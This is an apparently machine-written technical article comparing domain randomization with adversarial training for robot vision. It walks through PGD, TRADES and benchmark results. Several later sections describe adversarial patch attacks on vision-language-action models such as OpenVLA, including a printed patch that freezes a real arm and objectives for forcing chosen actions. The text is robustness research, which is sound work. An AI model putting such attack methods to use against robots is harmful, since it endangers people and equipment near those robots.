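# Domain randomization versus worst-case adversarial training for robot perception

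## Two ways to prepare a robot's vision for conditions it has not seen

Domain randomization and adversarial training are two methods of preparing a neural network for images that differ from its training data. In domain randomization, a program draws the textures, lights, camera position, and distracting objects in each training scene at random from set ranges. Adversarial training uses an optimizer to compute perturbations during training that raise the network's error, and the network trains on the perturbed images. Adversarial domain randomization combines the two by varying the scenes with settings picked by a learned adversary instead of drawn from a fixed distribution.

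Roboticists adopted domain randomization because they train many robots in simulation, which is fast and cheap but never matches the real world exactly. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) describe randomization as a way to keep the learner from overfitting to any one version of the simulator. The method got its present name in 2017, though they trace the idea to experiments in the 1990s. Adversarial training developed in computer vision, after researchers found that tiny deliberate changes to an image could make an accurate classifier fail. Both lines of research apply to robots that act on camera images.

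### A mug, a lamp and a sticker

For example, a robot arm bolted to a kitchen table has to find and grasp a mug, using a camera on a stand that points down at the tabletop. Its training images all show a bare pine table in daylight, and it rarely misses under those conditions.

A robot arm may have to recognize a mug on a new table, lit only by a lamp on the left, with a cereal box and some spoons around it. This is ordinary change, which nobody arranged to make the robot fail and which would be the same whatever network ran the arm. Somebody might instead place a printed sticker beside the mug, with a pattern computed on the robot's own network, or a similar one, to make the network's output wrong. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish uncertainty about the environment from attacks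 designed to mislead the network. Both reach the robot as unfamiliar pixels, but they are different problems and may need different remedies.

### The networks that run the arm

A *perception model* takes an image and returns a description of the scene, such as a mug's position, which separate software then uses to plan motion. A *policy* maps the robot's observations to its next action and does not need such a description. A policy's errors can compound because a wrong movement changes the next image.

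Most recent research on attacks against robot arms concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and most VLAs learn by imitating human demonstrations. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide a VLA into a visual encoder, which converts the image into lists of numbers; a language model, which combines those numbers with the instruction; and an action decoder, which produces motor commands. A manipulated image affects the rest of the system mainly through the visual encoder.

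OpenVLA is the usual target of adversarial attacks. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *OpenVLA*, trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations and publicly released its 7 billion parameters. It takes one image and an instruction such as "pick up the mug", and it returns seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. The second common target is pi-zero, from the company Physical Intelligence. According to Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, it has 3.3 billion parameters and takes two or three camera images and the robot's joint angles. It plans 50 actions at a time and can control a robot at up to 50 actions per second.

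An attack's success depends a good deal on which model it targets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed in *AttackVLA* that researchers had tested most earlier attacks only on OpenVLA and only in simulation, and they reran those attacks on other models. One patch attack made OpenVLA fail every task, while the same method made SpatialVLA fail about 55% of tasks and a faster-training variant of pi-zero fail about 25%. A defense may therefore perform differently on other models than it does on OpenVLA.

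### LIBERO, the usual test

Attacks and defenses for VLAs mostly meet on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and not to measure robustness. Researchers now generally report four suites of ten tasks each:

- **Spatial**: the arm must put a bowl on a plate, and two identical bowls differ only in where they stand.
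- **Object**: each task asks the arm to pick up and place a different object.
- **Goal**: the objects and their positions stay the same, and only the goal changes.
- **Long**: the tasks take longer sequences of actions. Liu and colleagues split these ten off from a larger suite of 100.

The standard measure is the failure rate, the share of trials in which the robot does not complete its task. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) ran each task 50 times, for 500 trials per suite, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Failure rates under attack have to be compared with the rates without one, which were about 25% for OpenVLA and about 15% for pi-zero across the four suites.

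Newer policies nearly always succeed on the unmodified LIBERO tasks. Six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) average between 96.5% and 98.1% success, and *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) estimates that LIBERO stopped separating the best policies within 12 months of its release. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that could not process the instruction, and it scored at or near the best reported results. A policy can apparently do well on LIBERO by recognizing which scene it is in. LIBERO can still show that an attack works, since a robot that stops succeeding has been disrupted, but high scores are poor evidence that a policy has learned to find the mug wherever it may be.

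A separate extension, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), tests ordinary change. It alters the 40 tasks along seven dimensions: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures, sensor noise and object layout. *CogACT2* (2026) puts the total at 10,030 test cases. In the original study, changed backgrounds did little harm to the policies. Changed lighting lowered the scores of several policies by only about 10 percentage points, but often lowered those of others by more than 60. The study attributes the difference largely to a second camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object up close and so depends less on the room's light. By August 2026, *StellaVLA* (2026) reported scores near the maximum on both background and lighting without retraining on the altered scenes, but changed camera viewpoints still left plenty of room for improvement.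 The new table and the evening lamp may therefore be the easier part of ordinary change for a current policy, at least in simulation. The mug robot is in a worse position because its only camera is on a stand.

### Average loss and worst loss

The two training methods pursue different mathematical goals. Domain randomization minimizes an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[\,L(\theta,\, g(x,\xi),\, y)\,\big]$$

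Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The pair $(x,y)$ is a training image and its correct answer, which for the mug robot is either the mug's position or the action a human demonstrator took, and $D$ is the distribution of such pairs. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. $\xi$ (xi) is a list of scene parameters, the simulator settings that can vary without changing the correct answer, such as the lamp's position or the table's texture. The engineer chooses $p(\xi)$, the distribution from which those settings are drawn, and $g(x,\xi)$ is the scene in $x$ rendered with settings $\xi$. $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average over". Muratore and colleagues write the goal as an average reward for the robot to maximize; replacing the reward with a loss gives the form above.

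Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ (delta) is a change to the image and $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. In much of the literature $S$ contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The maximum picks out the most damaging member of $S$ for each image, and the network then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on that one. For a deep network nobody can compute this maximum exactly, so in practice an approximate search stands in for it, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that raise the loss.

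If a simulator offers 1,000 combinations of light and texture, a network might miss the mug under exactly one of them. With a miss scored as 1 and a success as 0, the average loss is 0.001, which leaves training almost nothing to improve, while the worst-case loss is 1. The average describes the danger if the combination turns up by chance, since the robot then fails once in a thousand attempts. But if somebody who knows about the combination sets the lamp, the robot fails every time, and the worst-case loss is the better measure. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that worst-case training tends to overcompensate for rare events. It proposes an intermediate goal, which counts an image as a failure only if more than a chosen fraction of perturbations defeat the network. With that fraction set at 1%, the network in this example would pass, because it fails under only 0.1% of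 the combinations.

The two formulas also differ in what they vary. Domain randomization averages over scene parameters, while adversarial training usually maximizes over changes to pixels. If an adversarially trained robot withstands stickers better than a randomized one, the reason could be the maximization or the presence of stickers in its training set. To separate these explanations, an experiment would also have to include a robot trained on random stickers. A low worst-case loss over $S$ guarantees a low average loss over $S$, but it does not guarantee a low loss for changes outside $S$. For example, moving a lamp across the room changes many pixels by far more than the usual limit.

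### What "robust" has to specify

The worst-case goal depends on $S$, and choosing $S$ is part of stating a *threat model*. A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the network. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if the maker of the mug robot says only that it is robust, anyone can defeat the robot by putting a bag over the camera, and the maker can always reply that the claim did not cover bags.

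A usable threat model for the mug robot might assume an attacker who wants the robot to fail in any way and has a full copy of the network. The attacker may place one flat square sticker on the table, covering no more than 5% of the camera image and no part of the mug, but may not tamper with the camera, the arm or the instruction. Each of these assumptions could be changed. Some attackers want one particular wrong movement, which is harder to cause than just any failure. Attackers may also know less about the network. Xu and colleagues designed an attack that needs only the weights of the encoders, where two earlier ones needed the whole model, and *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) considers an attacker who has only the first few frames of the robot's run. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, because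 a defense should not depend on keeping its method secret. That assumption is reasonable for OpenVLA, since its weights are public.

Domain randomization also needs a statement of which conditions it covers, though its users less often call this a threat model. A claim that a system is "robust to lighting" means little unless it specifies the lamps, their brightness and their positions.

### Random and optimized patches

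The sticker in this threat model is an *optimized patch* (also called an adversarial patch), a visible region of the image whose pixels an attacker has computed to make the network fail. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the idea on image classifiers in *Adversarial Patch*. Their network labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when a small printed sticker lay beside the banana. To make the sticker work from different positions, they optimized it over many background images and over random placements, sizes and rotations. This technique, called expectation over transformation (EOT), uses random variation, as domain randomization does.

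In the robot experiments the patch simply replaces part of the image. Xu and colleagues write this as

$$x \oplus \delta = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $m$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Their patch measures 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area. Within that square the pixels may take any value, so this $S$ is very different from one that allows a faint change everywhere.

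A *random patch* is the same size as an optimized one but contains random values, which Xu and colleagues draw from a Gaussian distribution. It serves as the control because any patch hides some of the table and adds something unfamiliar to the scene. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses an ordinary, unoptimized patch as its control. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO tasks with no patch, 39.5% with the ordinary patch and 100% with the optimized one, so about 16 points of the increase came from having a patch in view at all and about 60 from the optimization. The attack also worked on a real robot arm. While the arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket, the experimenters brought a printed patch into the camera's view, and the arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

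These definitions make three questions about the mug robot precise enough to answer by experiment. First, does training on thousands of random tables, lamps and kinds of clutter lower its failure rate under an optimized patch, even when the attacker computes a new patch against the retrained network? Second, if the robot trains against optimized perturbations instead, does it still find the mug on a new table in the evening? Third, how many images and how much computing time does each kind of training require, and how much does it reduce performance on an ordinary day without tampering?

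## Training on randomized textures, lighting and distractors

To train the mug robot by domain randomization, an engineer builds a simulated table with a 3D model of the mug on it and writes a program that changes nearly everything else in the scene. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used the steps below to train a network that locates objects on a table. Later versions differ mostly in which settings they vary and how they choose the ranges.

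1. Choose the scene parameters and a range for each. Tobin and colleagues varied the texture of every surface, the number and position of the lights, and the camera, which could shift within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm and turn by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). Up to ten distracting objects stood on the table.
2. Draw a value for each parameter at random. Each surface got a plain color, a gradient between two colors or a checker pattern, and the colors were random too.
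3. Render the scene as an image.
4. Store the correct answer with the image. The simulator put the mug on the table, so its coordinates are already known and nobody has to label anything.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on a batch of these images, then go back to step 2.

The training images do not have to look real. Tobin and colleagues used the basic renderer that comes with the physics simulator MuJoCo and did not try to match the textures or lighting of their laboratory. They hypothesized that, with enough variation in training, a real photograph would be just one more variation for the network. This approach also avoids the large amount of work needed to build and render photorealistic scenes.

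Automatic labeling is harder for a policy because the label must give the right action, not just the position of an object. One solution is to train a "teacher" policy that reads exact positions from the simulator, then train a "student" policy to copy it using only camera images. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) did this for a humanoid robot that opens doors. For a humanoid that walks and carries boxes, *VLK* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated the movements with a separate motion model and the instructions by inserting object names into templates such as "walk toward the [object]".

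### Why the network stops using a random feature

If a mug is blue in every training image and nothing else is, the network can find it by looking for blue pixels. This gives as low a loss as learning the mug's shape, so training doesn't favor shape over color. Randomizing the colors removes this shortcut. A short calculation shows why for a network that minimizes squared error, as Tobin and colleagues' did.

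Let $y$ be the mug's position along the table, $s$ the information about its shape in the image, and $c$ its color. Suppose the network predicts $f(s)+h(c)$, where $h(c)$ is the amount by which color shifts its guess, with an average of zero over all colors. If the program draws $c$ independently of $s$ and $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(s)-h(c))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(s))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[h(c)^2\big]$$

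The cross term disappears because $h(c)$ averages zero and is independent of everything else. This leaves the error from shape alone plus a penalty for any use of color. For example, if half the colors shift the guess 1 cm to the left and the other half shift it 1 cm to the right, the mean squared error rises by 1 cm². Training therefore pushes $h$ toward zero. The same result holds for a real network, which can combine color and shape in more complicated ways than a sum, because the best prediction under squared error is the average of $y$ given everything in the image, and an independent color does not change that average.

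A network trained on randomized colors stops relying on an object being a particular color, but it can still use color contrast. A red mug on a green table has a visible edge where the colors meet, and the network can use that edge whatever the two colors are.

The calculation also covers only the colors and textures that the program draws. If there are ten, a large network can in effect learn a separate rule for each, and lacking a rule for an eleventh will not raise the training loss. This is a reason to expect the number of textures to matter, as Tobin and colleagues found.

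### When the task needs the feature

Randomizing color does harm if the instruction is "pick up the red mug". Suppose one mug is 10 cm left of center and another is 10 cm right, and the program recolors them at random without updating the label. The word "red" then no longer indicates which mug is the target, so the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the two positions, where there is no mug.

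Tobin and colleagues deliberately trained their networks to recognize each target by its shape and size, without using its color. The networks could therefore find an object even when others of the same color were nearby. For the same reason, such a network could not tell a red mug from a blue one of the same shape.

When training varies an object's color but the robot still needs color to follow its instruction, the instruction must change along with the image. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does this for demonstrations recorded on real robots, where no simulator can render the scene again. A vision-language model describes the recorded scene and edits one attribute of the description, such as an object's color. A video generator then redraws the whole recording to match the new description, using the outlines in the original frames as a guide. The robot's recorded actions stay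 the same. If the edit turns a black bowl red, the language model also rewrites "black bowl" in the instruction to match.

They tested this with 43 recordings of an arm picking up a red cube, and redrew each recording once with a blue cube and a matching instruction. With both cubes on the table and an instruction to take the blue one, the policy trained only on the originals failed all 21 trials, while the policy trained on both sets succeeded in 9 (43%). This is weaker evidence of color understanding than it looks, because the second policy succeeded in half its trials with a red cube alone and so might have scored about 25% by picking between the two cubes at random. They also ran no trials with both cubes and an instruction to take the red one, which would have shown whether the policy tended to pick blue regardless of the instruction.

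If a randomly chosen distractor looks like the target, the training data don't make clear which object the robot should pick up. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates simulated demonstrations for two-armed robots, therefore excludes distractors that resemble the target in appearance or meaning.

### The 2017 experiment

Tobin and colleagues note that Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a real drone through hallways with a policy trained in randomized simulated hallways, using about 200 ready-made, mostly realistic textures. Grasping, however, requires much more precision than avoiding walls. Tobin and colleagues believed that theirs was the first network trained only on simulated color images to control a real robot without pretraining on real photographs.

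They trained a separate network for each of eight geometric shapes, such as a cone and a cube, and tested the networks on 480 webcam photographs of a real table. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so randomization had not closed the gap between simulation and reality. The error was still small enough for grasping. A real robot using two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter. In 9 of 10 further attempts, the robot picked up a can of Spam from among food packages that had never appeared in training.

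Removing the kinds of variation one at a time showed which ones mattered. Distractors made by far the largest difference. With other objects on the real table, the average error was 1.8 cm for a network trained with distractors and 7.2 cm for one trained without them. With only the target on the table, the errors were 1.3 and 1.5 cm. The network trained without distractors had evidently learned to find whatever object was on the table, which works only when there is one. Training with distractors appears to have taught the other network which object to look for.

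Keeping the simulated camera in one place raised the error from 1.3 to 2.0 cm for an object alone and from 1.8 to 2.4 cm among distractors. The real camera never moved during the test, so these figures show how well the network tolerates a slightly misplaced camera but give little information about how it would handle a new viewpoint. The errors also varied so much from image to image that differences this small are weak evidence. Random noise in the images had almost no effect on accuracy.

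In one experiment, researchers kept the number of training images at 10,000 and varied the number of texture combinations. Accuracy fell markedly below about 1,000 combinations. With 1,000 combinations, a network trained on 10,000 images did about as well as one trained on only 1,000 images, so showing the same textures with the object in more positions added little. The researchers concluded that with little data, varied textures matter more than varied positions. In a separate test, accuracy kept improving up to about 50,000 training images.

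### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone still has to choose the randomization ranges. If they are too narrow, real scenes may fall outside them, and if they are very wide from the start, the network may struggle to learn anything. For an earlier robot hand that turned a block, OpenAI tuned the ranges manually, which took repeated trials on the real robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this tuning with an algorithm, automatic domain randomization (ADR), and used it to train both the policy that moved the fingers and the network that located the cube in camera images.

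ADR draws each scene parameter $\lambda_i$ uniformly between a lower bound $\phi_i^L$ and an upper bound $\phi_i^H$:

$$\lambda_i\sim U(\phi_i^L,\phi_i^H)$$

Each parameter's two bounds start out equal, so at first there is only one environment. The algorithm then picks one parameter at random, sets it to one of its bounds, draws the others from their current ranges, and measures how well the model does. Once it has enough results for that bound, it averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the bound moves outward by a fixed step, and if it falls to a lower threshold, the bound moves back inward. The vision network's score is the share of images in which all its estimates, such as the cube's position and orientation, are within a set tolerance. Training images come from the whole current range.

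For the mug robot, the lamp might start at a single brightness. Once the network reliably finds the mug, ADR gradually widens the range to include brighter lamps. If accuracy drops sharply, ADR narrows the range again. The network thus learns an easy version of the problem first, and nobody has to guess in advance how much variation it can handle.

Akkaya and colleagues also wanted wide ranges because they hypothesized that if there are too many environments for a model to memorize a solution to each, a model with memory will learn to adapt to whichever environment it is in. The hand solved a real Rubik's cube after training only in simulation, and they report signs of this adaptation in the hand's control policy.

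Like an adversary, ADR searches for the limits of what the model can do. When the model fails at a bound, however, ADR makes such scenes rarer, whereas an adversary would produce more of them. ADR also evaluates each bound by an average over all the other parameters, so a single combination of lamp and texture that makes the model fail badly would hardly affect the result. Akkaya and colleagues label one group of their randomizations "adversarial", but these disturbances come from networks with random weights, not from a network trained to make the policy fail. They stand in for physical effects missing from the simulator.

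### How much randomization helps current robots

The door-opening experiment separates the effects of texture and lighting especially well. Xue and colleagues trained the same kind of policy with six amounts of visual variation and tested each on unfamiliar doors, with 120 trials per door type. To vary the lighting, they surrounded the scene with one of 5,233 images that imitate different places and times of day. The table gives success rates in percent.

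| Surfaces in training | Random lighting | Push door, lever | Pull door, lever | Push door, bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | No | 10.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Random plain colors | Yes | 67.5 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| 10% of the textures | No | 58.3 | 50.8 | 76.7 |
| 10% of the textures | Yes | 79.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All textures | No | 73.3 | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| All textures | Yes | 85.8 | 80.8 | 85.0 |

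Most of the benefit comes from the crudest variation, random plain colors and random lighting, which raises success from 5–20% to 66–70%. This is close to what Tobin and colleagues used. Realistic textures add another 15 to 18 points. When the lighting also varies, training with a tenth of the textures lowers success by only 3 to 8 points compared with the full set. Xue and colleagues report that removing random lighting lowers success by 15 to 30%. With all the textures in use, their table shows a drop of 12.5 points for pushing a door with a lever, 25 for pulling one and about 8 for the push bar, so their range fits the two lever doors if it means a relative loss. On real doors, the full policy succeeded in 83% of trials, about as often as experienced people operating the robot by remote control.

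Wang and colleagues found an even larger effect of lighting. They tested whether their humanoid could walk to a named object in a simulated laboratory while the light and the camera's position varied. Without randomization in training, it succeeded 41% of the time. Varying only the camera raised this to 48%, varying only the light raised it to 87%, and varying both raised it to 90%. The camera's small contribution is not surprising, because it moved by at most 2 cm and 3 degrees in training. The light could come from any direction, and its intensity varied almost fourfold. The test varied the same two things as the training, so the 90% measures success under the kinds of change the engineers had anticipated.

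RoboTwin 2.0 varies clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and the wording of the instruction. To build its texture library, Chen and colleagues used an image generator to produce 20,000 pictures from 1,000 written descriptions of surfaces, and people filtered the images down to 11,000. In their main experiment, they gave some policies 9,600 extra simulated demonstrations with randomization and, as a control, gave others the same number without it. They then trained each policy on 50 unrandomized demonstrations of a new task and tested it in randomized scenes.

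Averaged over eight tasks, pi-zero succeeded 22.5% of the time without the extra demonstrations, 24.9% with the plain ones and 29.1% with the randomized ones. For RDT, another pretrained robot policy, the figures were 18.8%, 14.6% and 24.8%. Randomizing the demonstrations therefore raised success by about 4 percentage points for pi-zero and 10 for RDT, while adding plain demonstrations helped little or not at all. The benefit varied by task, and pi-zero did worse after randomized training than after plain training on a task that involved picking up two bottles.

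The gains on a real robot were larger but are harder to interpret. On cluttered tables with unfamiliar backgrounds, RDT averaged 9% after training on ten real demonstrations and 42% once Chen and colleagues added 1,000 randomized simulated ones. They did not test adding 1,000 unrandomized simulated demonstrations instead, so some of the gain may come from having a hundred times as much data.

A policy that already does well has less to gain. Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, on LIBERO demonstrations, with half of each training batch coming from redrawn videos. It scored 85.5% on a sample of *LIBERO-Plus*, against 82.3% for a policy trained only on the original recordings, and the two were about equal on ordinary LIBERO. The largest gain, 22.5 points, was on changed camera viewpoints, even though the video generator had not varied them on purpose. Scores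 rose by 7 points on changed background textures, which the generator had varied, and did not improve on changed lighting. Kim and colleagues suggest that mentioning lighting in the description may not change the light in the video very directly. The policy got worse at following reworded instructions, probably because the rewriting had moved its training instructions away from the benchmark's usual phrasing.

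The best current policies seem to tolerate moderate changes in appearance even without this kind of training, but several kinds of change at once still cause many failures on tasks that combine skills. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested twelve policies on household tasks with three levels of random visual change. The mildest level altered textures and lighting, the middle one also changed the camera and the shading of materials, and the strongest added distractors, lens distortion and a differently colored robot. On single-skill tasks, the policy DM0.5 succeeded 90.1% of the time with no changes, 89.3% at the mildest level and 83.0% at the strongest. On tasks that combined several skills, its success rate fell from 65.7% with no changes to 42.5% at the strongest level.

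### How the tests choose their conditions

All these experiments test the robot under conditions that somebody fixed in advance or a program drew at random. Tobin and colleagues photographed a table under the room's existing light. Xue and colleagues drew textures from a held-out set, *LIBERO-Plus* is a fixed list of altered tasks, and LocoManiLab's program generates each scene from a random seed. Nobody searched for the lamp position or texture that would make the tested network fail, or computed a patch against it. The success rates therefore reflect the average loss over the chosen conditions, not the worst-case loss.

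## Training against optimized perturbations

Before each update of the network's weights, adversarial training searches for a damaging change to the training image. This search, called the *inner loop*, uses the network's current weights, so the damaging images change as the network learns.

### The loop step by step

Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) as the inner loop. For a single training image, one round goes as follows:

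1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within a limit $\epsilon$ (epsilon), the most that any pixel may change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it shows whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ (alpha) in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the result, so that any pixel now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit.
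5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have run $K$ times.
6. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the final image, using the original correct answer.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, the sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the clipping. The answer $y$ stays the same throughout because a faint change to the picture does not move the mug.

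PGD might miss the worst perturbation because it only follows the gradient of the loss from its starting point. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly equal. The team conjectures that no gradient-based attack will do much better, but accepts that a few isolated, more damaging perturbations could exist. A single large step is a poor substitute for PGD's repeated steps. When $\epsilon$ was large, networks trained on one-step perturbations learned to handle the narrow set of images those perturbations produce, but had no resistance to PGD.

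### One step by hand

Suppose a very small network looks at three pixels with values between 0 and 1, computes the score

$$s=0.5x_1-0.2x_2+0.1x_3$$

and reports a mug if the score is above zero. The mug is there, and the pixels are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The score is 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.07, so the network is right. The loss grows as the score falls, and each pixel may change by at most 0.1.

The gradient of this score is just the list of weights. To lower the score, the search has to darken the first and third pixels, whose weights are positive, and brighten the second. With each pixel at its limit, the score falls by

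$$0.1\times(0.5+0.2+0.1)=0.08$$

which leaves −0.01, and the network misses the mug. No permitted change does more damage, because every pixel is already contributing as much as it can.

Starting from the original image, PGD with steps of 0.04 reaches the limit of 0.1 in three steps. The total shift in the pixels is 0.04 after the first step and 0.08 after the second. The third step would bring it to 0.12, but clipping reduces it to 0.1. The score falls from 0.07 to 0.038, then 0.006, and finally −0.01. For a linear score, a single step of 0.1 would have given the same result. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD has to recompute it after each small step.

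The weight update then raises the score of the perturbed image. The perturbation can lower the score by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a larger weight allows a larger drop. The third pixel adds 0.02 to the score and the perturbation can remove only 0.01, so the pixel is still useful. If its value were 0.05, it would add only 0.005 while the perturbation could still remove 0.01, and the update would shrink its weight. Adversarial training of a linear score therefore discourages reliance on weak cues that an attacker could easily reverse.

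### How much the loop helps

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and trained with seven PGD steps of size 2. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since a more thorough search may find perturbations that lower it.

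On handwritten digits, a much easier problem, accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest one. Network size also mattered. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

### TRADES: weighing accuracy against stability

The loop above trains only on perturbed images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant called TRADES, which keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty if the network's output changes under perturbation:

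$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for image $x$. The first term measures error on the clean image. The second measures the largest disagreement the inner loop can find between the clean and perturbed outputs. The engineer chooses the second term's weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$. The inner loop has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the disagreement is at its minimum at the clean image and the gradient there is zero.

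On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 increased accuracy under attack by another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. With a larger network and $\beta$ set to 1, TRADES reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under attack, slightly better than the 87.3% and 47.0% achieved by the method of Mądry and colleagues. Setting $\beta$ to 6 gave 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under attack.

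Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show how accuracy and robustness can conflict. They divide a line into strips of width $\epsilon$ and alternate the correct label from strip to strip. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can always change its answer by pushing a point into a neighboring strip. A classifier that gives one answer everywhere is wrong half the time, and no attacker can make it worse. In this problem, though, the push moves the point to where the other label is correct. When faint noise is added to a photograph of a mug, the correct label is still "mug", so the toy problem does not show that a robot's vision must lose accuracy to become robust.

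Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalty term does not depend on the correct label, so training can also use unlabeled images. This could be useful for robots, because camera footage is much cheaper to collect than human demonstrations.

### Faint changes and patches

Both methods protect only against the changes in $S$, which in the experiments above are faint changes to the whole image. An attacker limited to such changes can alter all 150,528 numbers in OpenVLA's input image, but each only slightly. An attacker using the square patch of Xu and colleagues can alter only 7,500 of those numbers, but can set each to any value.

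The patch formula given earlier put the patch in one fixed place. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, use a more general form, in which the patch can appear at different positions and angles:

$$A(x,\delta,t)=(1-m_t)\odot x+m_t\odot R(\delta,t)$$

Here $t$ is a placement of the patch, $R(\delta,t)$ is the patch rotated and skewed for that placement, and the mask $m_t$ equals 1 where the patch lands and 0 elsewhere. The threat model limits the area of the mask but not the colors inside it.

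A network trained only against faint changes has no guarantee against a patch, and it can fail even against faint changes somewhat larger than those used in training. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues lost accuracy sharply soon after the perturbation exceeded its training limit. Brown and colleagues argued in 2017 that defending against small changes alone was not enough, because attackers may not care whether anybody notices the change. People who see a printed patch may not understand its purpose and may mistake it for art.

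The patch is also the more realistic physical threat to a robot. To apply a faint change, an attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the network. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this to OpenVLA, running PGD again for every frame. An attacker with that much access to the robot's software could perhaps change the motor commands directly. A patch only has to be in the camera's view, and the attacker can compute it days earlier on another computer.

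In one version of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker can only submit images and instructions to the policy and observe its actions, so keeping the weights secret would not rule out the attack.

### What a robot patch is optimized to do

An attack on an image classifier succeeds once the label is wrong, but a slightly wrong movement may not matter. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement and rotation into 256 steps, and being one step off barely changes where the gripper goes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, therefore designed three objectives around the robot's actions:

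- Make the action as different as possible from the correct one. If the gripper should move slightly left, the patch pushes the output toward the fastest movement to the right.
- Turn the gripper's movement away from the correct direction in three-dimensional space.
- Produce a particular action chosen by the attacker, such as no movement along one axis.

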